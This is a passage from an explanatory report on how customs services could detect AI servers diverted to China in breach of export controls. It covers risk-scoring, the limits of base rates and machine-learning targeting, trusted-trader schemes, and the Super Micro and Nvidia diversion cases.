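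Even less information remains if the goods enter a free trade zone and leave under a new waybill, which may not show that the crate came from Taiwan. Malaysia's permit requirement for AI chips in transit would provide some of the missing information, but only when traders apply for the permit.

### A waybill for "computer components"

Suppose a diverter sends four H200 servers from Taipei to Hong Kong through Kuala Lumpur, on a single waybill that describes them as "computer components". The shipment weighs 520 kg without packaging, and the diverter declares a value of $26,000. The servers that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 travelled under a similar description. Malaysian customs doesn't publish its scoring rules, so the points in this table and the 50-point cut-off for a review are invented. The example also assumes that the officers have the house waybill and a declared value, which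 a transit hub may not get.

| Field | What the data show | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Vague, but common in the electronics trade | 5 |
| Packages and weight | Four crates of about 130 kg, ordinary for machinery or electronics | 0 |
| Value per kilogram | $50, plausible for cheap parts | 0 |
| Shipper | Taipei wholesaler with years of regular exports | 0 |
| Consignee | Hong Kong company with no earlier shipments | 15 |
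| Route | About 5,800 km, when a direct flight is about 800 km | 20 |
| Forwarder | Handled a misdeclared shipment last year | 15 |
| Total | | 55 |

The shipment scores 55 and goes to an officer. No single field would have been enough to send it there. New companies receive their first shipment every day, and forwarders often send cargo by indirect routes because a connecting flight has cheap space. The forwarder may have known nothing about last year's false declaration.

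The most revealing fact about the shipment is its value per kilogram. At the October asking price in China, the four servers are worth more than $3.3 million, or over $6,000 a kilogram. A rule that adds 25 points for electronics worth more than $2,000 a kilogram would raise the score to 80, but only if the diverter declared the true value. The false value of $50 a kilogram looks ordinary for the goods described on the declaration, so an officer would have to know what is in the crates to see that it is far too low.

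The diverter can also remove the warning signs one at a time. Using a forwarder with a clean record lowers the score to 40, below the cut-off. A few months of small, genuine deliveries to the Hong Kong company lower it to 25. If the diverter sells the servers to a Malaysian front company first and sends them on under a second waybill, each leg is a direct flight, so the route adds no points and the score falls to 5. These steps take time and some money, but little compared with a cargo worth millions.

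An officer who reviews the waybill can find things the score leaves out. For example, the consignee may share its address with dozens of other companies, or may have no website and no staff. The officer can also ask the forwarder for the invoice and a better description. CBP's proposed manifest rule for ships would ban descriptions such as "general cargo" and "freight of all kinds", but "computer components" is a little more specific, and an officer might well accept it.

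Lowering the cut-off would catch more of these shipments but also flag many lawful ones. A new repair company in Hong Kong that orders replacement parts through the same forwarder on the same flights would also score 55. Measuring how often real systems flag the right cargo is especially difficult for rare goods such as diverted servers.

### Tariff codes and controlled chips

Tariff codes are of limited use in finding export-controlled chips, even if a code looks like a better search term than a vague description. Nearly all trading countries use the Harmonized System, an international list that gives each type of goods a six-digit code. The list classifies computers by type of machine or part, while export controls depend mainly on how fast the chip calculates.

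Complete servers normally fall under heading 8471, which covers data-processing machines, including laptops and office computers. Server circuit boards often fall under 8473.30, the code for computer parts and accessories. Bare processors are in 8542.31, along with the chips in cars and washing machines. An H200 card, which needs a US licence for export to China, can have the same code as an RTX Pro 5500, which doesn't need one.

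Classification also requires judgement. One exporter may classify an accelerator card as a computer part, and another as a complete processing unit. Customs services care most about such distinctions when they affect the duty. Many countries charge no duty on either category under the Information Technology Agreement, a 1996 trade deal, so officers have little financial reason to dispute the code.

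Governments can add their own digits after the six international digits of a tariff code. Taiwan or Malaysia could create a separate national code for chips above a performance threshold, which would make lawful trade easier to count and help Malaysia find out who imports them. But smugglers could still declare the code for ordinary computer parts, and an officer would need to identify the chip to prove the code wrong. The American control number distinguishes an H200 from a permitted card, but it is recorded in the US export filing, and a waybill between two Asian airports has no field for it.

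Tariff codes can still help when combined with other data. A company that has imported furniture for ten years and then receives goods under 8471 is worth checking, as is a shipment whose code and description don't match.

### When targeting begins with a tip

The description so far applies when officers have no idea which shipment is illicit. Their work is quite different if an informant or investigator has already named a company.

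The Automated Targeting System uses both strategic and tactical rules. According to GAO, strategic rules look for general threats, or for relationships between data within one record or across several. These rules would add the points for a new consignee or a strange route. Tactical rules respond to specific intelligence and usually look for an exact entry, such as a company's name. CBP tests strategic rules repeatedly before using them, but can generally update tactical rules in time to act on a tip.

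Officers at CBP's National Targeting Center can also search all cargo entering the country for a match. Some of them can use classified databases that officers at the ports may not have. If BIS learned that a Hong Kong company was about to receive servers, a customs service that knew the company's name could hold every shipment addressed to it. The value, route and description would hardly matter, and customs would stop the waybill that scored 5 if the name was on it.

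A tip can go out of date within days, because a diverter who suspects a leak can switch to another shelf company. Published blacklists are especially prone to this problem, because the diverter can read them too. Officers can get more out of a tip if they search for what the old and new companies share, such as a phone number, a warehouse or a forwarder. The extra account data that CBP now collects on inbound air cargo would be valuable for such searches on exports from Asia.

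Tips also have to reach the right country. American investigators and chip companies may know which buyers look suspicious, but the officers who can stop the shipment work in Taipei, Kuala Lumpur or Hong Kong. Malaysia requested a list of Nvidia's customers partly to get this information. With it, the country's customs department could compare known buyers with later export declarations and look for servers being re-exported.

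The distinction also matters for judging seizures. If officers open a crate because an informant gave them the waybill number, the find is evidence of good intelligence but very weak evidence that the scoring rules would have selected the crate without the tip.

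## How accurate targeting is, and why rare cargo is hard to find

Without a tip, customs depends on the score to pick out the illicit shipments. Three measures describe how well it does this:

- True positive rate, or recall = illicit shipments flagged ÷ all illicit shipments
- False positive rate = lawful shipments flagged ÷ all lawful shipments
- Precision, or hit rate = illicit shipments flagged ÷ all shipments flagged

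Overall accuracy, the share of all shipments that a system classifies correctly, is nearly useless for judging how well the system finds rare cargo. If 200 shipments in a million are illicit, a system that never flags anything is 99.98% accurate.

GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) uses machines that check parcels for explosives to explain the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Parcels with explosives tend to produce a stronger signal than harmless ones, but the signals overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. A lower threshold catches more explosives but causes more false alarms. Risk scores have the same trade-off because some lawful shipments score higher than some illicit ones.

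The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random selection gives a straight diagonal, and a good system's curve bends towards the top left.

Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. Customs needs better data or better rules to get a better curve. The curve can also get worse without any change to the system, for example if lawful trade starts to look more like smuggling. Officers would notice a rise in false alarms, but they wouldn't see the extra smugglers they missed.

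The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Zhou argues in *Data mining in customs risk detection with cost-sensitive classification* that accepting a false declaration can do more harm than doubting a true one, and builds that difference into the model. Missing a diverted pallet of AI servers probably matters much more than delaying a lawful one by a day, which is a reason to set a low threshold if there are enough officers to handle the flagged shipments.

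### Two hundred illicit shipments in a million

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000,000 shipments, 200 contain diverted AI chips. A rule flags 80% of these and 1% of the lawful shipments, which would be a very good result for a customs system. It flags 160 illicit shipments and 9,998 lawful ones, so its precision is 160 ÷ 10,158, or 1.6%. If officers have time for 1,000 examinations and choose at random among the flagged shipments, they will catch about 16 of the 200.

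In general, if *p* is the illicit share of all shipments,

precision = (true positive rate × *p*) ÷ (true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, most of the shipments the rule flags are false alarms. The table compares two improvements to the rule with applying the original rule only to 5,000 air shipments of servers, which include the same 200 illicit shipments.

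| Case | Illicit flagged | Lawful flagged | Precision | Illicit caught with up to 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, all cargo | 160 | 9,998 | 1.6% | 16 |
| Rule that flags every illicit shipment | 200 | 9,998 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Rule with half the false positive rate | 160 | 4,999 | 3.1% | 31 |
| Original rule, 5,000 server shipments | 160 | 48 | 77% | 160 |

Narrowing the range of cargo screened helps far more than refining the risk score. Officers can examine all 208 flagged server shipments with most of their time left over. To reach 77% precision on all cargo, the rule could flag only about one in every 21,000 lawful shipments. If officers screening all cargo started with the highest scores, they would probably catch more than 16 diverted shipments, but they would still spend most of their time on lawful cargo.

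This approach depends on customs knowing which shipments contain servers. Suppose half of the diverters declare their servers as "computer components" and so stay out of the narrow stream. The rule then flags 80 illicit shipments and the same 48 lawful ones. Precision remains fairly high, at 62.5%, but customs catches only 40% of the illicit shipments. A broader stream, such as all heavy electronics consignments on certain air routes, would include more of the disguised servers. Weight is harder to falsify than a description because airlines need to know it to load the aircraft safely.

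The false positive rate would probably also rise in a narrow stream, because a lawful server shipment looks much more like a diverted one than a crate of furniture does. If the rule flagged 10% of the lawful server shipments instead of 1%, precision would fall to 25%. But the rule would flag only 640 shipments in total, so officers could still examine all of them.

### How the United States measured its own system

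The 2012 GAO audit contains rare public figures on the accuracy of a working customs system, covering the Automated Targeting System's national security rules for sea cargo from summer 2011 to spring 2012. The system had rated 6.3% of the shipments in which an examination found a threat as high risk, compared with 3.6% of examined shipments without a threat. The other 93.7% of shipments with threats had medium or low scores, so officers had examined them for some other reason, such as their own research.

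These rates are hard to interpret because no American examination had ever found a terrorist weapon in a sea container. A consulting firm therefore defined substitute threats, which were shipments whose contents or handling might resemble those of a terrorist shipment. The 6.3% measures how well the score found these substitutes, so it is weak evidence of how well the score would find real weapons and no evidence of how well it would find AI chips.

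Both rates also cover only examined shipments. CBP examined nearly all high-risk cargo but only a small share of the rest, so the calculation would have missed most threats with low scores. The true positive rate for all cargo was therefore probably below 6.3%. The false positive rate must also have been below 3.6%, since the system rated less than 1% of all arriving shipments as high risk.

Even the audit's summary mixes up the measures. It describes them as percentages of high-risk shipments, which would make one of them precision, but the main text calculates them as percentages of the shipments with or without a threat. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that about one high-risk shipment in sixteen contained a threat, which is not what the figure in the main text measures.

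An earlier version of the rules had a true positive rate of about 20%, but CBP had since changed how it calculated the rate, so the two results aren't comparable. CBP had set no target for either rate and did not calculate them until about 18 months after it introduced the new rules. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to compare future versions with the existing one, and promised regular reviews against targets by September 2013. It does not appear to have published newer rates.

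For air cargo, the 2021 audit describes checks on whether airlines submitted their data and responded to CBP's requests. Compliance matters because flagging a shipment doesn't help if it flies anyway. The department's inspector general sampled 309 requests about high-risk air shipments from fiscal 2017 and 2018 and found that airlines had not fully resolved 138 of them before departure. The programme was voluntary for most of that period. Even perfect compliance would not show how many dangerous shipments the system fails to flag.

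Test shipments are one way to measure how accurate targeting is. By May 2007, CBP had run about 26,000 mock shipments through its targeting system by computer. A customs service could go further with AI chips and send real servers under false descriptions, which would be much safer than testing with live explosives. But these tests can only measure how well the system detects the disguises the testers think of.

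### Models that learn from past examinations

In a rule-based system, officials choose the warning signs and their weights, whereas a machine-learning model derives them from past declarations and inspection results. The best-documented example of such a model is DATE, which Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) tested on 1.93 million import declarations from Nigeria. Nigerian officers inspected nearly every shipment, so the data include an inspection result for almost every declaration.

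DATE starts with 100 small decision trees. Each tree sorts declarations using questions such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kg and whether there are more than five items. Each path through a tree becomes a combination of warning signs. A neural network then uses attention, which gives inputs different weights, to estimate which combinations matter most for a given importer and tariff code. The network predicts the probability of fraud and the extra revenue from an inspection.

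The researchers trained DATE on earlier years and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. The table shows the results if officers examine the declarations with the highest predicted probability of fraud. The false positive rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Share examined | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
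| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 8.2% |

These are excellent results. Even a perfect model could have found only 45% of the frauds with a budget of 1%, because there were more than twice as many frauds as examinations. Choosing the importers with the worst records gave a precision of 11.4%. Decision trees without the neural network reached 90.0%, so most of DATE's advantage at that budget came from the trees and the data. The neural network helped more at 2%, where the trees alone reached 66.2%.

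A flaw in the data may have made the task easier. For fraudulent declarations, the Nigerian system had supplied officers' corrected values instead of the false ones importers had declared. These values were on average 66% higher than those of a typical declaration. When the researchers cut the values of the fraudulent declarations by about 40% and repeated the test, precision at 1% stayed above 92%. That is reassuring, but real importers probably understate values by much more varied amounts.

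Few customs services have as much data as Nigeria. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) cites World Bank figures for 90 countries, about 40% of which physically inspect less than 5% of shipments. Its model, also called GraphFC, is designed to use uninspected shipments too. The model links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, and passes information along the links. It first uses all declarations to learn which ones belong together, then uses the inspected ones to learn which declarations are fraudulent.

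The researchers tested GraphFC on data from three unnamed countries. In one version of the test, they hid the inspection results for a random 95% of the training data.

| Country (share illicit) | Results available for training | Precision and recall, 1% examined | Precision and recall, 5% examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.2%) | 5% | 4.5%, 3.5% | 3.0%, 11.8% |
| A (1.2%) | All | 8.7%, 6.9% | 5.6%, 22.2% |
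| B (4.1%) | 5% | 40.1%, 16.2% | 20.0%, 40.5% |
| B (4.1%) | All | 96.3%, 38.9% | 39.6%, 80.1% |
| C (8.2%) | 5% | 86.9%, 9.2% | 53.5%, 28.2% |
| C (8.2%) | All | 91.2%, 9.6% | 58.7%, 31.0% |

In country B, GraphFC lost more than half of its precision at the 1% budget when most results were hidden. DATE's precision fell much further, from 93.7% to 15.2%. In country A, however, DATE found slightly more of the fraud than the main version of GraphFC at both budgets when results were scarce, although the paper reports that GraphFC consistently improves on earlier models.

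Of the three countries, country A is the most similar to a search for rare cargo, and neither model did well there. Random selection of 1% of declarations would find about 1% of the fraud. With all results available, GraphFC found 6.9% of the fraud in country A and 38.9% in country B. Since random selection would find the same share in both countries, country A's low fraud rate alone can't explain the gap. Fraud there must also have been harder to tell from lawful trade.

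The results for new importers matter because diverters often use new companies. With 5% of results available, officers in country B who examined the top 1% of declarations from new importers would have had a precision of 54% with GraphFC and 7% with DATE. In country A, the precision would have been 5% with GraphFC and 7% with DATE.

### Newer methods and the traces that chips leave

More recent work still concentrates on false values and prices. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) reports that value per unit and deviation from the usual price were the best predictors of suspicious aluminium trades, and that trade volume and the reporting country mattered less.

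*Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), a study motivated by fraud against the European Union's budget, expresses doubt that learned models can easily solve the problem. It describes outlier detection, which looks for declarations unlike the rest, as the most effective approach. Its own method checks the digits of numbers for signs that they were made up. In many collections of real amounts, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented amounts often don't follow it.

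Outlier detection could suit chips because it needs no examples of past diversion, but one such method in the Nigerian test had a precision of only 5.6% at a budget of 1%. Other outlier methods may do better, especially within a single type of goods. Digit tests need many declarations from the same trader, and a front company that makes three shipments and disappears doesn't provide enough.

The larger difficulty is that these models are designed to detect evasion of customs duty. The World Customs Organization (WCO) describes DATE to its members as a way to estimate the risk of undervaluation and the extra revenue from an inspection. Chip diversion is far rarer than undervaluation, which is common and leaves a trace in the price. Diversion may leave no such trace, because the price is correct if the company lies only about who will use the servers, and even a false price can pass as normal,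 as in the "computer components" example.

Expected revenue is also a poor guide. Where computers are duty-free, correcting a false description may bring in little besides sales tax, so a customs service that ranks shipments by expected revenue could put a pallet of diverted servers near the bottom of its list.

Rarity would also lower the precision of a model designed for chips. If the model separated diverted chips from other cargo as well as DATE separated fraud at the 1% budget, it would flag about 83 of the 200 illicit shipments and 750 lawful ones in the hypothetical million. Its precision would be 10%, compared with DATE's 93% in Nigeria.

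Even that is optimistic, because DATE had about 64,000 fraudulent declarations to learn from. No customs service is likely to have more than a tiny fraction as many cases of diverted AI chips. Services could pool their cases. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* proposes a platform that shares patterns of fraud between countries while protecting local trade data, and tests it on over 8 million import declarations. Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore could try something similar for chips, although they would probably still have few cases between them.

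### Customs learns only from what it opens

If officers don't examine a shipment, they usually never find out whether it was illicit. Past decisions about what to examine therefore determine which results are available, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose 200 shipments are illicit, and officers find 20 of them by opening only shipments with high scores. All 20 had high scores, so the system's measured true positive rate is 100%, but its actual rate is 10%.

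A model trained on these records learns what smugglers looked like when officers caught them. It then directs officers to similar shipments, and the new finds seem to confirm its predictions. If smugglers switch to established companies, the training data may never include an example. The GraphFC test doesn't capture this problem because the researchers hid results at random, while at a real port the missing results belong mostly to shipments that looked safe.

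The usual remedy is to collect data by examining some shipments at random, which may also deter smugglers. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, using several years of data from three African countries where officers inspected nearly all shipments. They simulated a customs service that starts by inspecting every shipment and cuts the rate to 10% over several weeks. Each week the model learned only from the shipments selected for inspection. In one version DATE chose all of them, and in the other it chose 90% and the rest were picked at random.

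The table shows the revenue recovered near the end of the simulation, as a share of the most that any selection could have recovered.

| Country | DATE alone | 90% DATE, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 60% | 62% |
| N | 83% | 84% |
| T | 16% | 57% |

In country T, DATE failed when it learned only from examinations it had chosen itself. Trade patterns there had changed quickly. For one group of clothing products, for example, a different country became the main supplier within a few years. Random examinations gave the model information about the new patterns, and precision rose from 14% to 42% of the best possible. In the other two countries, random examinations made little difference but did not reduce revenue.

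The random part used only 1% of all shipments. More sophisticated ways of choosing those shipments, such as picking varied declarations that the model was unsure about, raised revenue in country T by only about one percentage point more. Examining shipments entirely at random recovered just 8% to 11% of the possible revenue, so random selection can supplement targeting but not replace it. The Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, which is behind much of this work, has also studied how to adjust the share of exploratory inspections as trade changes.

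The United States already examines some cargo at random through CBP's Compliance Measurement Program, which samples shipments from customs entries. GAO judged the sampling method statistically valid. In 2006 CBP had no automated way to compare the results with those of its targeting system, but in 2008 it introduced a system to record what examinations found. A similar programme in Malaysia would miss servers on their way to Hong Kong unless it also sampled transit cargo.

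For AI chips, the main problem with random examination is again the low base rate. If 200 in a million shipments were illicit, officers would need to examine 5,000 at random to find one on average. If they examined 1,000, they would find nothing about four times in five, and could then say with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.3% of shipments, or 3,000 in the million, were illicit.

Randomly examining 200 of the 5,000 server shipments in the narrow stream would find about eight illicit ones, if officers could recognise them. That would be enough to estimate roughly how common diversion is, and would give a model its first few examples from shipments it hadn't selected.

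When a diverter's declaration is accurate, the officer will record the shipment as lawful, and that record trains the model to rate similar buyers as low risk. To correct the record, someone would have to visit the buyer months later and check whether the servers are still there.

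## Trusted-trader programmes and the misuse of a good name

Customs services also rate some companies, known as trusted traders, as low risk after vetting them, and therefore examine their cargo less often. The American scheme is the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which CBP set up in November 2001. More than 11,000 companies belong to it, and members bring in over half of US imports by value. Most other countries call their version an Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) scheme and follow standards that the WCO adopted in 2005.

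### Joining, and what members get

CTPAT is a voluntary programme to which importers, exporters, carriers, customs brokers and some foreign manufacturers can apply. Applicants fill in an online security profile covering their buildings, staff, computers, container seals and choice of business partners. CBP checks the applicant's record and has up to 90 days to certify or reject the applicant. Specialists then visit, usually within a year, to compare the profile with what happens at the company's sites, including some abroad. CBP calls this visit validation and repeats it at least every four years.

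A 2006 law, the SAFE Port Act, ties the benefits to these steps. Before validation, CBP may lower an importer's risk score by no more than 20% of the high-risk threshold. After validation, the importer can get a lower score, fewer examinations and priority when CBP examines its cargo. If the 50-point cut-off in the "computer components" example worked like the high-risk threshold, even the discount before validation could take off 10 points, which would let the shipment that scored 55 pass without a review.

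CBP has advertised that importers in the programme are four to six times less likely than others to undergo a security or compliance examination. CBP can suspend or expel a member that falls below the standards or gives false information, and the member can appeal.

The European Union has two kinds of AEO status. One gives access to simpler customs procedures, and the other covers security and resembles CTPAT. Applicants for either need a clean customs and tax record, orderly accounts and enough money to meet their obligations. National customs officers audit the company before they grant the status, whereas CTPAT gives limited benefits before officers visit the company.

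Under mutual recognition, two customs services accept each other's vetting. The United States has had such an arrangement with Taiwan since 2012, so CBP can treat a vetted Taiwanese exporter as lower risk without repeating all the checks. Hong Kong and mainland China also recognise each other's trusted traders. Trusted-trader status can therefore reduce examinations at several borders.

### Does checking members less catch more smugglers?

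The argument for trusted-trader programmes is that most trade is lawful, vetting can identify much of that lawful trade, and examining it less frees officers to examine the rest.

Few people would dispute that most trade is lawful, but the schemes also need members' cargo to be cleaner than everyone else's.

Suppose half of a port's 100,000 shipments come from members, and officers have time for 3,000 examinations. If they examine members at a fifth of the rate for other firms, they will check 1% of members' shipments and 5% of the rest. Without the scheme, the rate would be 3% for everyone. Let *m* be the share of illicit shipments that travel under members' names. The chance that officers examine a given illicit shipment is

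1% × *m* + 5% × (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 10%, the chance is 4.6%, so the scheme helps a good deal. At 50% the scheme makes no difference, and at 80% the chance falls to 1.8%. Smugglers who understand this have a reason to raise *m* by joining the scheme, buying a member company or bribing a member's employee.

The benefit therefore depends on the quality of the vetting, and GAO's early audits of CTPAT found serious weaknesses. *Cargo Security*, a 2005 audit, reported that CBP was lowering importers' risk scores after reviewing information the importers had supplied about themselves. CBP had visited only about a tenth of certified members. By 2008 it had given its specialists an electronic checklist, but every answer was set to "no" by default, so reviewers couldn't tell whether a specialist had found a weakness or skipped the question. GAO also found that CBP had no systematic way to make sure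 members carried out the improvements it recommended. These audits are old, and CBP has since rewritten its security criteria. The European Court of Auditors judged the EU's AEO programme solid in 2023 but found that member states applied it unevenly.

Vetted companies do carry contraband. In June 2019, officers in Philadelphia found about 18 tonnes of cocaine aboard the *MSC Gayane*. Crew members had hoisted the drugs from small boats at sea and hidden them in containers. The ship's operator, the Mediterranean Shipping Company, was a CTPAT member, and CBP temporarily suspended its membership. The case shows how a few insiders can misuse a large company's good standing, but we can't tell from one seizure how *m* compares with members' share of trade. To estimate that, customs would have to examine random samples of members' and other firms' cargo and compare the finds.

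It is also unclear how much time the American programme frees. When GAO compared examination rates for a 2017 audit of CTPAT, members' rates were not consistently lower than those of other companies. CBP then checked its figures and found errors going back years. It had been promoting the benefit without reliable data to measure it, though the errors also mean that the audit doesn't prove members got no benefit.

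### What the vetting covers

CTPAT deals mainly with the security of cargo on its way to the border. Its specialists check whether an outsider could enter the warehouse, replace a seal or slip something into a container, because the programme was created to guard against terrorism. According to GAO's 2012 audit, CBP officials thought that terrorists were unlikely to send a weapon of mass destruction in a container, but that the consequences could be catastrophic if they did.

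Officials enforcing chip controls need to know whether a sale is honest and who will use the servers. A company can have excellent locks, guards and seals and still sell to a front company, in which case its security helps the diverter by protecting the servers in transit.

Some of the vetting is more relevant to diversion. CTPAT requires members to screen new business partners, and its criteria mention money laundering. The EU expects applicants that trade in licensed goods to have procedures for handling the licences. But a firm with good procedures can still be deceived by a false document, or employ someone who helps to write one.

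### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company founded in 1993, is one of the best-known makers of AI servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

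The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* makes the following allegations. Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for the company's own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False records convinced the manufacturer's staff that Company-1 was the end user.

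Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment in which Liaw urged a buyer, "Let us run fast before May 13!" One possible reason for the rush is a broader American licensing rule that was due to take effect in mid-May, although the government withdrew it before then.

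The group allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies, to get past the manufacturer's compliance team. The manufacturer audited one of Company-1's warehouses in August 2025. The group later reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department check, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

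An inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers can be deceived by someone who loosens the stickers with a hair dryer and moves them to other machines. Switching on a random sample of the machines and reading the serial numbers stored in their chips would be a much better test, but it takes more time and expertise.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang had not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In August, Liaw's trial was set for March 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against Chang or Liaw.

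On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment in the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a further defendant, alongside Liaw and Chang. ABC15's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive accused of conspiring to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the blacklisted cloud company. The suspicions about Megaspeed have led to a criminal charge, which prosecutors have yet to prove.

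### What customs could have seen

The Justice Department's account of the March charges doesn't mention a trusted-trader scheme. With or without one, customs would have had little reason to suspect the first part of the route, because a well-known American manufacturer was sending its own products to its own facilities in Taiwan. The next shipment went to the customer named on the order. The alleged lie was about what that customer would do next, so the customs declarations for both shipments could have been accurate.

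The last leg offered a better chance of detection, because someone had removed the manufacturer's packaging and the cargo was leaving for China. A single consignment might still have looked ordinary, especially if the papers described it as computer parts, but the total would have been harder to disguise. In a separate case described below, a reseller ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers weighing some 235 tonnes without packaging, about as much as two Boeing 747 freighters can carry. The actual number was probably lower, since newer servers cost more, but it would still have been a lot of heavy electronics in a few weeks.

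Customs in Company-1's country could have looked for this pattern by matching imports with later exports. An officer would compare the weight and number of servers a company received with the cargo that left its warehouses soon afterwards. If the logistics firm appeared as the exporter, the officer would also need the pick-up address to link the export to the import. Matching records takes little work compared with opening crates, and it doesn't require the declared value or description to be true.

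The officer would then need a legal reason to stop the cargo. Malaysia's permit requirement could have provided one, but it came two months after the busiest period in the indictment.

### Relying on sellers to check their customers

Sellers know much more about a buyer than customs does. They negotiate the order, see who pays and can ask to visit the data centre. American export rules rely on this knowledge. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites BIS guidance that warns companies against "self-blinding", or avoiding information that might reveal a problem. The letter argues that Nvidia cannot delegate this responsibility. Nvidia's chips often reach the user through a server maker and a reseller, so each company may be tempted to assume that another has done the checking.

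BIS has also published warning signs for sellers, including some specific to data centres (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*). But FDD, a Washington think tank, criticised later Commerce guidance for not mentioning any duty on chip producers to check that orders don't end up with Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries (FDD 2026).

Super Micro's internal investigations show how a review can miss a problem. In 2024 a board member led an investigation of 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut notes that court records place the alleged scheme in the same period. A second investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, but led to dismissals and other measures among sales, support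 and business development staff.

In other cases, outside buyers deceive the seller. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes charges against Greg Lui, owner of the Californian reseller EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used false end-user documents to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies paying for AI servers is odd, but a customs officer normally wouldn't see the payment, although a bank would. The Wire China describes another case, in which investigators say a Houston shell company bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo, a large computer maker.

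In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, over exports of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to a prosecution document cited in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), company staff must visit any client buying more than eight high-end AI servers. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China and another 56 never left Taiwan. One batch of exactly eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. That may be a coincidence, but a fixed threshold gives buyers a reason to keep orders at or below it. Prosecutors accuse the Nvidia manager of authorising the chips' release, and a site visit does little good if the person approving the sale is part of the scheme.

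Megaspeed was a far larger customer, having bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) reports that federal investigators visited the company in Singapore in June 2025, but that the Commerce Department did not restrict it until 23 November 2026. Government delay is therefore part of the problem.

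Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* on 2 October that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling. Nvidia had defended its approach in March, after the Super Micro charges. In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, a spokesperson called strict compliance a top priority and said that Nvidia worked closely with customers and the government. They also called diversion "a losing proposition", because Nvidia doesn't service or support diverted systems. Losing support must make the servers less valuable, but the alleged scale of the Super Micro scheme suggests that many buyers accept the loss.

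Nvidia sent inspectors to customers, phoned them to check that they were real businesses, and cut its list of authorised clients by more than half, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. The cut suggests that the old list included many firms that Nvidia could not or would not vouch for under its tighter checks. It doesn't show how many were diverting chips, since honest small companies may also have failed.

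In early December, Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, said the Justice Department had no evidence that Nvidia was breaking the law, according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). Nvidia's checks could still have gaps, because a seller can obey the law and fail to spot a front company.

Even a correct address may not show who controls the buyer. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sells advanced chips to nominally American-owned companies under Chinese control and lists them as "preferred" or "elite" partners. The November licensing rule exempts many companies with American headquarters or parents, so sellers have to find out who controls such a buyer. A customs officer who sees only the buyer's name and address cannot determine this for them.

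## What happens when a suspect shipment is opened

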